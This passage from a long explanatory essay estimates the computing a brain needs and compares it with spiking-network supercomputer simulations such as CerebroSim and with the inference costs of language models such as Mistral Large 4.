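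Delays also affect what the brain has to compute. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains that the brain has to compensate by predicting, because muscles respond slowly and signals take time to travel along nerves. By the time the brain receives a signal about where the hand is, the hand has moved. A machine with faster wiring would need less prediction, but still some, because motors and limbs take time to move. An exact copy of the brain would therefore include some compensation for delays that the machine doesn't have.

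The brain's pace may be partly a result of having muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the body sets this pace. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within similar time windows in small and large animals. If he is right, muscles are part of the reason the brain runs at its present pace, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine without them.

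### The hundred-step rule

The other limit concerns tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, since adding more slow units doesn't shorten such a chain. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this fact to work out something about the brain's methods. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs and pass on a signal, yet people do complicated things, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred. With half a second for the task and five milliseconds for each neuron, the arithmetic is:

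500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

So when someone recognises a coffee cup, a chain of neurons firing one after another can be at most about 100 neurons long. An ordinary computer program can do very little in 100 instructions. Moravec allowed that many just to detect an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image. The brain must therefore do most of the work in parallel, with huge numbers of neurons active at each step.

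The exact number of steps is not important. In the recordings described earlier, an average of 1.4 milliseconds passed between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's, which would allow about 360 steps in the half-second. At 10 milliseconds a step there would be 50, and the eyes and muscles also use up part of that time.

A hundred steps can still involve an enormous amount of work. At 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, the brain gets through 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^14 in half a second, or at least 50 billion per step.

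*Brain* (2014) uses two tasks to illustrate the difference between parallel work and a long chain of steps. People looking at a page of nearly identical lines of text immediately see the one that is different, without reading every character, because the eyes and brain can process the whole page in parallel. A laptop can multiply the first 100 whole numbers together in less than a millisecond, while a person takes far longer. The way people usually do this task, each multiplication needs the previous product.

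The rule is easy to overstate because one neuron's step may be a complicated operation. Beniaguev and colleagues needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to imitate a single cell, so 100 steps in the brain might correspond to a network several hundred layers deep. The rule also applies only to quick responses. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of five milliseconds, so not all thinking has to be done in short chains.

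The rule is mostly good news for anyone building a machine. If perception takes no more than a few hundred steps, a machine that can do enough work at each step doesn't need a fast clock to keep up with a person.

### One fast circuit in place of many neurons

A machine also doesn't need a separate circuit for every neuron. Suppose one circuit performs a billion operations a second, or a million every millisecond. Izhikevich's neuron model, described earlier, takes 13 operations per millisecond. If each neuron has 3,880 synapses and its neighbours fire 3.2 times a second on average, about 12 spikes reach it every millisecond. Allowing one operation for each spike gives:

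13 + 12 = 25 operations per neuron per millisecond

1,000,000 ÷ 25 = 40,000 neurons

The circuit updates the neurons one by one and returns to the first in time for the next millisecond. The results are the same as if 40,000 circuits had run in parallel, because each update depends only on spikes from earlier milliseconds.

A circuit running ten times faster than real time could simulate only 4,000 neurons. Simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about two million such circuits.

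Memory sets a tighter limit. The 40,000 neurons have 155 million synapses, which take up about a gigabyte at seven bytes each. That is too much for the small, fast memory next to a processor's arithmetic units, so most of the data has to go in slower memory further away. Every millisecond, the circuit has to update stored values in nearly 500,000 scattered places. If it waited 100 nanoseconds for each one, a millisecond of brain activity would take about 50 milliseconds to compute, even if the arithmetic could keep up with real time. Real processors reduce the delay by overlapping some of the waits. Engineers can also divide the neurons among more circuits, each with its own fast memory, but then the circuits have to send each other spikes.

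### A simulation that ran faster than the brain

A recent simulation shows how far this approach can go. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard test network of 77,169 neurons and about 3 × 10^8 synapses, which represents the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. They used four Graphcore chips designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, or separate processors, each with its own fast memory, so each core simulated about 13 neurons.

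The network ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so a day of its activity would take about an hour to compute. The previous record, about 20 times, came from a system of 35 boards with reprogrammable chips. Changing the neuron model on that system often means redesigning the circuit, while on the Graphcore chips it means recompiling some code, which takes seconds.

The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. In each step, the cores update their neurons and list the ones that have fired. They send these lists to the cores that store the matching synapses. Those cores look up each synapse and add its weight to the receiving neuron's input. Updating the neurons took the least time and delivering the spikes took the most.

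Each step lasted about 8,000 clock ticks, at 1.85 billion ticks a second, although the average core had only 13 neurons to update and about 16 synaptic events to deliver. The steps took this long partly because the cores have to wait for each other. Each core divides its work among six threads, or streams of instructions, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread had nearly seven times the average number of synapses to process in a step.

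With eight chips, the simulation ran at most 15.6 times faster than real time. Each core handled half as many neurons, but the spikes had to travel between more chips, and the extra communication added more time than the smaller workload saved. Schöfmann and colleagues think larger systems might suit networks that need more computation per neuron or whose activity stays local. This network needed at least four chips to fit in fast memory. The next larger standard models have at least ten times as many neurons and would be hard to fit, so the result can't simply be scaled up to a whole brain.

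The experiment also supports the argument that speed doesn't change the result. An earlier run of the same network on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for brain simulation, was 20 times slower than real time, and the new run was about 450 times faster than that. Schöfmann and colleagues compared 15 minutes of simulated activity with output from an established simulator on ordinary processors. The firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons matched well enough to pass the field's standard tests. But the network does not learn or perform a task, so the comparison covers only the neurons' activity, not what a brain would do with it.

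### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister raised a different question about speed by measuring people instead of neurons. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about 10^9. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

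2 words a second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second

A choice among 32 equally likely keys would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that the average character carries only about one. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Meister explained the result differently to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

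The calculation counts only the differences that matter to the task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or a millisecond later does not. In Jiang's example of solving a Rubik's cube, the choice of which face to turn counts, but finger placement, grip and small corrections by touch do not. The estimate measures how fast people make choices and leaves out most of the work of carrying them out.

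To test whether the typist's fingers are the slow part, Zheng and Meister looked at a record-breaking solver who studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. The solver took these in at about 12 bits a second while moving little, so finger speed was not the limit in this case.

Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the selecting and prioritising of information, at 3 to 4 bits a second. The result also depends on the unit of analysis. *What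 Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for speech when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. The figure of 10 bits a second is best read as a round number, since the estimates span a factor of ten.

The figure for the senses comes mainly from the eye. One light-sensitive cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about six million of them, which gives about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. The resulting ratio of 100 million between input and output is less surprising given that the input figure includes every change in light a cone can register, while the output figure includes only what matters to the task.

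Critics of the estimate have focused on output. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that it leaves out what the nervous system does to keep a person standing or walking, or to recover from a trip. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) quotes him as calling the figure "airtight" for conscious tasks, but he thinks that including unconscious ones could raise it a great deal. He and the neuroscientist Andrew Pruszynski published a critique in 2025. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in high data rates, argues that carrying out a complex action is itself part of conscious experience because it involves continuous feedback between the senses and the motor system.

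Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article in Caltech's magazine, reports that Meister accepts that unconscious processing could carry much more information but knows of no case in which someone has learned or responded much faster that way. Zheng and Meister also discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that fact perfectly takes only about two bits.

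This reply works better for learning than for movement. A person who trips recovers with fast, fine adjustments, without any deliberate choice, and the number of bits in that recovery depends on how precisely someone measures the joints. Zheng and Meister acknowledge this and rely on a task to determine how fine the measurement should be. Much of the detail in the movement might count as noise if the task is "don't fall over", but the rate will be far higher if the task is to produce the right force in each muscle. The two sides agree fairly well about conscious choices, but an engineer building a robot also has to provide the muscle control.

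### A few bits can take a lot of computation

A brain-like machine could need a lot of computing power even if it produced only 10 bits a second. The number of bits in an answer measures how many alternatives it rules out, not how much work it takes to find. Specifying one of 32 legal chess moves takes five bits, but Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes to choose one.

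Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image classifier with 650,000 artificial neurons that assigns a 1.2-million-bit picture to one of 1,000 categories, an answer of about 10 bits. ResNet-152, the larger classifier described earlier, performs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, or about 10^9 FLOP per bit of its answer. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is right for a brain that produces 10 bits a second, the brain uses the equivalent of 10^14 FLOP per bit. Information theory gives no reason to think that figure is too high or too low.

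Zheng and Meister give some reasons to wonder what so many neurons are for. A model of just 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about how macaques make simple perceptual decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. But experiments like these usually involve choosing between a few options, while an everyday activity like making tea involves about 45 small subtasks, each with its own demands on the eyes and hands. Zheng and Meister speculate that the brain may need billions of neurons to switch between thousands of such tasks.

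The low rate is more informative about storage. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would accumulate about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than four gigabytes. That is below even Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) made a lower estimate in 1986. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports that he thought people learn about two bits a second and keep about two billion bits over a lifetime. Because the brain has far more synapses than that, he suggested looking for models in which "marvels are produced by profligate use of capacity". If he is right, the brain uses a lot of machinery to handle very little information, so a low rate of learning is no reason to expect a low rate of computation.

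### Speed as an advantage for machines

Once a machine can do what a brain does, there is no obvious reason for it to run at the brain's pace. A simple calculation suggests that it could run far faster. Suppose a chip ticks a billion times a second, an active neuron fires 100 times a second, and reproducing the work behind each spike takes 1,000 ticks in sequence:

1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000 times faster

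This is about latency, and it assumes enough circuits to work on all the neurons at once and no delay as spikes travel between them. Throughput has to increase as well. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain in real time, running it 10,000 times faster would take 10^19 FLOP/s. Schöfmann and colleagues' chips have almost twice the clock speed of the one in the calculation, but the network ran only 22.7 times faster than real time. Machines that match the brain's abilities in some other way might exceed that speedup, since they would not have to deliver every spike. Even a 22-fold gain would be valuable, because it would fit a year of thinking into about 16 days.

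Machines may also have an advantage in doing several things at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and output would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery". A program's owner can run many copies of it at once if there is enough hardware.

A system can be faster without reasoning better. In tournaments of the strategy game *StarCraft*, organisers let programs play against people only if the programs keep to a rate of actions that people can sustain. Without this limit, a program with a worse strategy could win by giving more commands than its opponent could. Professional players reach about 1,000 actions a minute in the most intense battles.

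Extra steps improve the answer when a method can use them. A chess program that searches further ahead usually plays better, and a system with time to spare can check its work. But if a program has a wrong rule for how the knight moves, running it faster won't correct the error. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up the parts of a problem that depend on the outside world, such as waiting for cells to grow in a biology experiment.

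Zheng and Meister overlook this when they write that machines will excel at every human task "simply because" their computing power doubles every two years. Their survey shows that people make choices slowly, so a machine could make them much faster, but it doesn't show that a machine will choose well at tasks for which nobody has found a method.

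## What simulations at human-brain scale have needed

Researchers have now simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used about 1% of the machine's arithmetic capacity. Storing the synapses and delivering spikes to them were much harder than the arithmetic.

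### One cycle of a simulation

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, linked by a fast network. Each node holds a share of the neurons and usually the synapses through which those neurons receive spikes. The program repeats the same cycle as the Graphcore simulation described earlier, and each cycle covers a small fraction of a second of brain time. In each cycle, the nodes update their neurons, list the ones that have fired, send each other these lists, and apply the spikes at the matching synapses.

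The nodes don't have to exchange spikes after every update. If every spike takes at least one millisecond to reach another neuron, a program with steps of a tenth of a millisecond can update its neurons ten times between exchanges.

Modern processors can update neurons efficiently because the numbers sit side by side in memory and all go through the same calculation. They handle spikes at synapses poorly. Applying a spike takes a single addition at each synapse, but the program first has to fetch the synapse and then find the receiving neuron's input, which is usually somewhere else in memory. Processors fetch data in blocks and keep recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache, which helps only if the program soon needs the neighbouring numbers. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) explains that brain simulations make poor use of the cache because each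 neuron fires only occasionally and its synapses are spread over thousands of parallel processes.

Researchers disagree about which part of the cycle takes the most time. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in a companion paper with the same main title, report that for simple neurons, delivering spikes to synapses takes longer than either communication or neuron updates. Golosio and colleagues think communicating spikes between nodes takes the most time. *OACM* (2026) also identifies communication as the slowest part, and describes processors sitting idle as they wait for each other while many small messages fill the network. The answer probably depends on the network, the software and the number of nodes, but none of these papers identifies arithmetic as the slowest part.

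### The K computer, the Digital Brain and a mouse cortex

In 2013 a team led by the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The machine took 40 minutes to compute one second of activity, a real-time factor (computing time divided by simulated time) of 2,400. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the computer, not learn about the brain.

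According to Dice's *supercomputer launches worlds largest neuronal network simulation* (2013), Diesmann said that if a computer of this class could represent 1% of the brain's network, exascale computers would be able to simulate all of it. The K computer performed about 10^16 FLOP/s, and 100 times that is 10^18, or exascale. But the simulation's 10.4 trillion synapses are 1% of the total only if the brain has 10^15 synapses, and are about 10% if it has 10^14. Diesmann's calculation also scales up the entire machine 100 times, including its memory, so it doesn't show how much arithmetic the simulation needs. At best, the larger network would still run 2,400 times slower than real time on the larger machine.

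The Digital Brain reached 86 billion neurons in 2024, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, or GPUs. Golosio and colleagues point out that it saves memory by not storing information about individual synapses. Its designers also worked hard to reduce the traffic between GPUs. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) explains that some groups of neurons exchange far more spikes than others, so dividing the brain carelessly among GPUs overloads some links and leaves others nearly empty. The remedy is to choose which neurons share a GPU, and which route each spike takes, so that traffic stays balanced and each GPU communicates directly with as few others as possible.

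A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex modelled fewer neurons in much more detail. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The neurons were biophysical models, which calculate the flow of charge inside the cell instead of treating the cell as a single point. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, supplied data on real mouse cells and their connections.

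Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for this run. That is about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about 280,000 in CerebroSim. Most of this nearly 3,000-fold difference probably comes from the more detailed neurons, though part could come from a difference in speed relative to real time. The run still reached less than 2% of the 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s that Fugaku achieves on the TOP500 ranking's standard test.

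| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 82,944 processors |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 18,432 nodes |

Both simulations with as many neurons as a human brain are sparsely connected. Carlsmith estimates that the real brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The Digital Brain falls below that range, and CerebroSim is near the bottom of it.

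### How CerebroSim works

Starting from brain scans, Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 small blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536. They gave each block neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter, which put about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. They then used scans that track water moving along nerve fibres to set the share of each block's connections that went to every other block. Each block contains simple neurons that add up their input, gradually lose charge, and fire when they reach a threshold. Random input stands in for everything the model leaves out.

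The program splits this simulated network among 294,912 processes, 16 on each node. On average, a process has to send spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of only 357 bytes. LineShine's communication network, like most, works near full speed only when it carries packets of several thousand bytes. The team calculated that messages this small would use about 4.4% of its capacity.

CerebroSim therefore bundles spikes that are going the same way and sends them through intermediate processes, which unpack each bundle and sort the spikes for the next stage. Because the brain has its own delays, a spike has to arrive an average of 76 steps after the neuron fires, so the program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare capacity to send others early. The receiving neuron still gets its input at the correct step. Compared with a standard method, in which every process receives every spike and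 discards those it doesn't need, this improved the whole program's performance by 59% to 262%.

Delivering the spikes causes another problem because a processor divides this work among several threads. If two spikes reach the same neuron in the same step, two threads may change the same number at once, and one change can get lost. Many programs make threads take turns, which slows the program down. CerebroSim gives each thread its own set of receiving neurons, so no other thread writes to them. The team also put the synapses in the processor's fastest memory and had the program fetch the next one before it was needed, but memory still limited this stage.

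Feng and colleagues avoided storing most of the synapses. Their program draws each synapse's target, weight and delay at random, using a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, so it can discard a synapse and recreate it exactly when the next spike comes. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and recreating the synapses cut it to 21.8%.

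This only works because the synapses never change. Learning gives a synapse a weight that depends on its history, which a random number generator can't reproduce. CerebroSim's model does not learn, so none of its 100 trillion weights contains any knowledge. If the model did learn, the largest memory saving in the paper would disappear.

### One per cent of the machine

Each LineShine node can perform up to 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. For the nodes that CerebroSim used, this gives:

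18,432 nodes × 120.6 × 10^12 = 2.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 1.1% of that peak and about a fortieth of exascale.

The machine can do much better. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the TOP500's standard test, about 80% of its peak. A chemistry program that won a major supercomputing prize reached 58.9% of the peak of the nodes it used, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026), which cites the prize announcement. But on the test Dettmers used for his forecast, which depends heavily on moving data, LineShine reaches only 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, very close to CerebroSim's rate. The match is partly luck, because the two programs do different things, but it suggests that low arithmetic rates are normal on this machine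 for work that mostly moves data.

The 1% figure understates how busy the processors were, because looking up a synapse or sorting a message takes instructions that don't count as floating-point operations.

Feng and colleagues also tried the full model on fewer nodes. It needed at least 4,608, and the reason they give is memory. Those nodes have a combined peak of:

4,608 nodes × 120.6 × 10^12 = 0.56 × 10^18 FLOP/s

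So a machine with about half of exascale peak speed can hold and run this model. Like the machine in the full run, it would use little of its peak speed. The full run used four times as many nodes and was about 3.8 times faster, which implies that the smaller group sustained roughly 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Adding nodes helps less once each has too little to do. When simulating half the brain, the program kept 93% of the ideal speedup up to 9,216 nodes but only 71% at 18,432, because the nodes finished their calculations before the spikes had arrived.

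These figures don't reveal how much computing it takes to keep up with a brain. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't say how much brain time that covered, so there is no real-time factor to compare with the K computer's. The total is roughly:

24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2,900 seconds = 7 × 10^19 FLOP

Running the simulation in real time would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, far more than exascale, if the run covered one second of brain activity, but only 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s if it covered 1,000 seconds. CerebroSim is therefore good evidence that a network of this size fits on a machine below exascale, but we can't infer from it whether such a machine could run the network in real time.

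### The memory sum

At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the weights alone take up 100,000 gigabytes, far more than the 10 to 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allowed for what a person knows.

AMD's MI355X, a current AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take about 350 of them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, an American machine with more than 4,000 of these chips and 1.1 million gigabytes of memory. Lux could hold 11 bytes for every synapse, but at 64-bit precision it performs only about a third of an exaFLOP per second.

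Real simulations need more than one byte per synapse, because they also have to store each synapse's target and delay. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, though a node that only has to identify its own neurons can use fewer. Golosio and colleagues fitted 2.53 billion synapses onto a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most 25 bytes per synapse. The 4,608 nodes that CerebroSim needed have about 2.65 million gigabytes in total, or at most 27 bytes per synapse. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the memory holds other data or stays empty.

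Memory bandwidth is a separate constraint. LineShine's processors have 32 gigabytes of very fast memory each, which they can read at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. At one byte per synapse, the number of processors needed to keep up with real time depends on how often the program reads each synapse:

| What the fast memory has to do | Processors needed |
|---|---|
| Hold all the weights | 3,125 |
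| Read each weight when a spike arrives, 0.1 to 1 times a second | 3 to 25 |
| The same, but each read brings in a block of 64 bytes | 160 to 1,600 |
| Read every weight each millisecond | 25,000 |

At Carlsmith's firing rates, a program that reads synapses only when spikes arrive runs out of memory long before it runs out of memory bandwidth, even if it wastes 63 of every 64 bytes it fetches. A program that checks every synapse each millisecond needs more than half of LineShine's 45,360 processors just to read them. These hardware estimates are minimums, calculated as if all the processors shared the work equally and never waited for data, which no real simulation achieves.

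### Jülich's projection for JUPITER

Diesmann's group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has continued this work with GPUs. It contributed to the paper by Golosio and colleagues, which presented a faster way to build a network directly in GPU memory. For the model of the macaque's visual areas, this method cut construction time from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation itself ran at nearly the same speed as before, about 15 times slower than real time.

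Their largest run used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. The computing centre's rules didn't allow a larger run. To test larger sizes, they had four processes on one node build their shares of a much larger network, as though thousands of other processes were building the rest. This measures how much memory each GPU needs and how long construction takes. But most of the network doesn't exist, so no spikes travel through it and the method can't estimate how fast the simulation would run.

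From these results they projected that all of Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10^13 synapses, about 10% of those in the human cortex. JUPITER, Jülich's exascale computer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. By their estimate, that is about as many neurons as the cortex has, but less than a third of its synapses.

The projection looks reasonable for memory. It matched measured use well at the slower settings, which save GPU memory by keeping part of the data in a node's ordinary memory. At the faster settings, the real runs needed more memory than predicted.

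Some press reports treated the projection as a result. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had "demonstrated" a network the size of the cortex running on JUPITER. The paper describes no such run, and there is little sign of one since. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, a company blog post, lists one brain project among the machine's achievements, CytoNet. This AI model learned to analyse the arrangement of cells in images of 21 brains, and it doesn't simulate spikes. ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026) also names CytoNet. Neither list is presented as complete, so a full simulation may have run without being included.

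### Traversed edges per second

If arithmetic doesn't limit a simulation, FLOP/s is a poor way to compare brains with computers. The link-following test that AI Impacts used instead measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points in a network. In this test, which is the basis of the Graph500 ranking of supercomputers, a computer builds an enormous random network, starts from one point, and finds every other point it can reach. Its score is the number of links divided by the time taken. The computer does almost no arithmetic and spends its time fetching scattered data and passing messages between nodes, much as it does when it simulates spikes.

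AI Impacts puts the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS, which is its estimate of the brain's synaptic events per second. Fugaku passed 10^14 TEPS on the Graph500 test in 2020, which puts it within that range, although it is not an exascale machine. Comparing TEPS directly also avoids converting the brain's figure into FLOP/s.

But the test is easier than a brain simulation in some ways. Its links have no weights or delays, and the search needs to reach each point only once, whereas a neuron has to receive every spike. The fastest programs also skip many of the links counted in their scores. The test is harder in another way, because its random network has no neighbourhoods. Many of the brain's connections are short, and a program can keep those within one node. TEPS measures something closer to the bottleneck than FLOP/s does, but a good score doesn't prove that a machine could simulate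 a brain.

Counting synaptic events also shows how much depends on the firing rate. The neurons in the largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran fire about eight times a second:

2.59 × 10^12 synapses × 8 spikes a second = 2 × 10^13 synaptic events a second

This is as many as AI Impacts' low estimate for an entire brain, though the network has fewer than 1% of the brain's neurons. If Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second is right, networks that fire this often make the brain look much harder to simulate than it is.

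### The size of a brain

Thomas Nowotny, who studies neural simulation at the University of Sussex, thinks simulations "of the size of a brain" are possible but simulations "of the brain" are not. Tangermann's article quotes him and also gives Diesmann's argument that large networks are still worth building because they can do qualitatively different things from small ones. Both can be right, since a large random network may behave in ways that no small one does and still have little in common with a real brain.

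CerebroSim uses scans to set the strength of the connections between blocks of tissue. But an average block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and CerebroSim sets at random which of these neurons connect and how strongly. Researchers can trace individual connections only in much smaller brains. The map of a fruit fly's brain, completed in 2024, has 54.5 million synapses, and a human brain has at least 1.8 million times as many.

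The rules by which the connections change are also unknown. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters for the whole brain. Studying learning would also require much longer runs. At 15 times slower than real time, a day of brain activity takes 15 days to compute, and ten years of childhood would take 150 years.

Checking a simulation requires recordings of brain activity, which are missing too. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but it tracks changes in blood flow, which are much slower than spikes. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from a tiny fraction of the neurons. Feng and colleagues write that no method yet captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model and describe the differences, but they don't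 compare either version with recordings from a person. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional MRI signals, which they call a promising direction for research. Until someone resolves it, there is little evidence that the simulated activity resembles a real brain's.

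## The computing needed to run a trained system and to train it

Today's language models do some of the brain's work without simulating neurons, and we can calculate fairly directly how much computing they need. Running one copy of a large model takes about a two-hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. Training the largest model with a published compute estimate would take an exascale computer about 16 years.

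### Running one copy of a model

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because the French company Mistral has published its size. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active (Mistral, 2026). According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the numbers differ because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, known as experts, but uses only four of them at each step, along with one that it always uses.

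For each token, an active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. For one stream of text at 50 tokens a second, this gives:

52 × 10^9 active parameters × 2 FLOP × 50 tokens a second = 5.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's figure is about 190 times higher, and exascale about 190,000 times. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people speak.

The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and attention in each layer works with lists of 8,000 numbers. Comparing a new token with one earlier token takes about 16,000 FLOP per layer, and using the result takes about 16,000 more. Over 60 layers, that is about 2 million FLOP for every earlier token. After 50,000 tokens, attention takes about as much arithmetic as everything else the model does. After a million,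 the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, it would bring the total to about 10^14 FLOP/s. These dimensions are illustrative round numbers, and many models use kinds of attention that need less arithmetic. But even this total is only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.

The model also has to process its input before it can answer. For a model with the same dimensions, processing a million tokens takes about 10^18 FLOP, which would take an exascale computer about one second and a 10^15 FLOP/s computer about 18 minutes. An operator who stores the intermediate results only has to do this once for a given input. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input but $0.07 if it has already stored the results.

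Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which increases the total computation but not the computation per second. At about 10^11 FLOP per token, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second. If a person solves the same problem in 20 seconds, the model would have to run 20 times faster to match that time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. That may be hard even with many chips, because each token depends on the ones before it.

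Running many copies of a trained system at once can take more than exascale computing. About 190,000 streams of Mistral Large 4 would together use 10^18 FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that at most nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

AI companies already operate far above exascale, at least in low-precision arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so their combined peak was about 3.5 × 10^21. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year to serve its products, which now have around a billion users. Half of that peak, divided among those users, is less than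 2 × 10^12 operations a second each, so the company's total reflects how many people it serves.

### Memory before arithmetic

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to running a single copy. The operator has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters available, because the next token may need different experts. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a version compressed to 4 bits takes up about 610 gigabytes, and that Mistral specifies four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips to run it. A single stream would use less than 1% of the arithmetic capacity of one H100, an older chip.

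The processor also has to read the active parameters from memory for every token. At 4 bits each, they take up 26 gigabytes, so 50 tokens a second requires a memory bandwidth of 1,300 gigabytes a second. The RTX 4090 in Byrnes's gaming computer has 16 times the arithmetic speed needed, but it can read only about 1,000 gigabytes a second. Data centres reduce this problem by serving many users together, so that each read can contribute to several answers.

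Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes these limits into account by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold on this measure in the year to mid-2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. The index is a calculation and can be too optimistic. In a test with one open model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half the predicted rate. Still, the gap between the two growth rates is a good reason not to judge a machine's ability to run AI by FLOP/s alone.

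### Comparing the model with a brain

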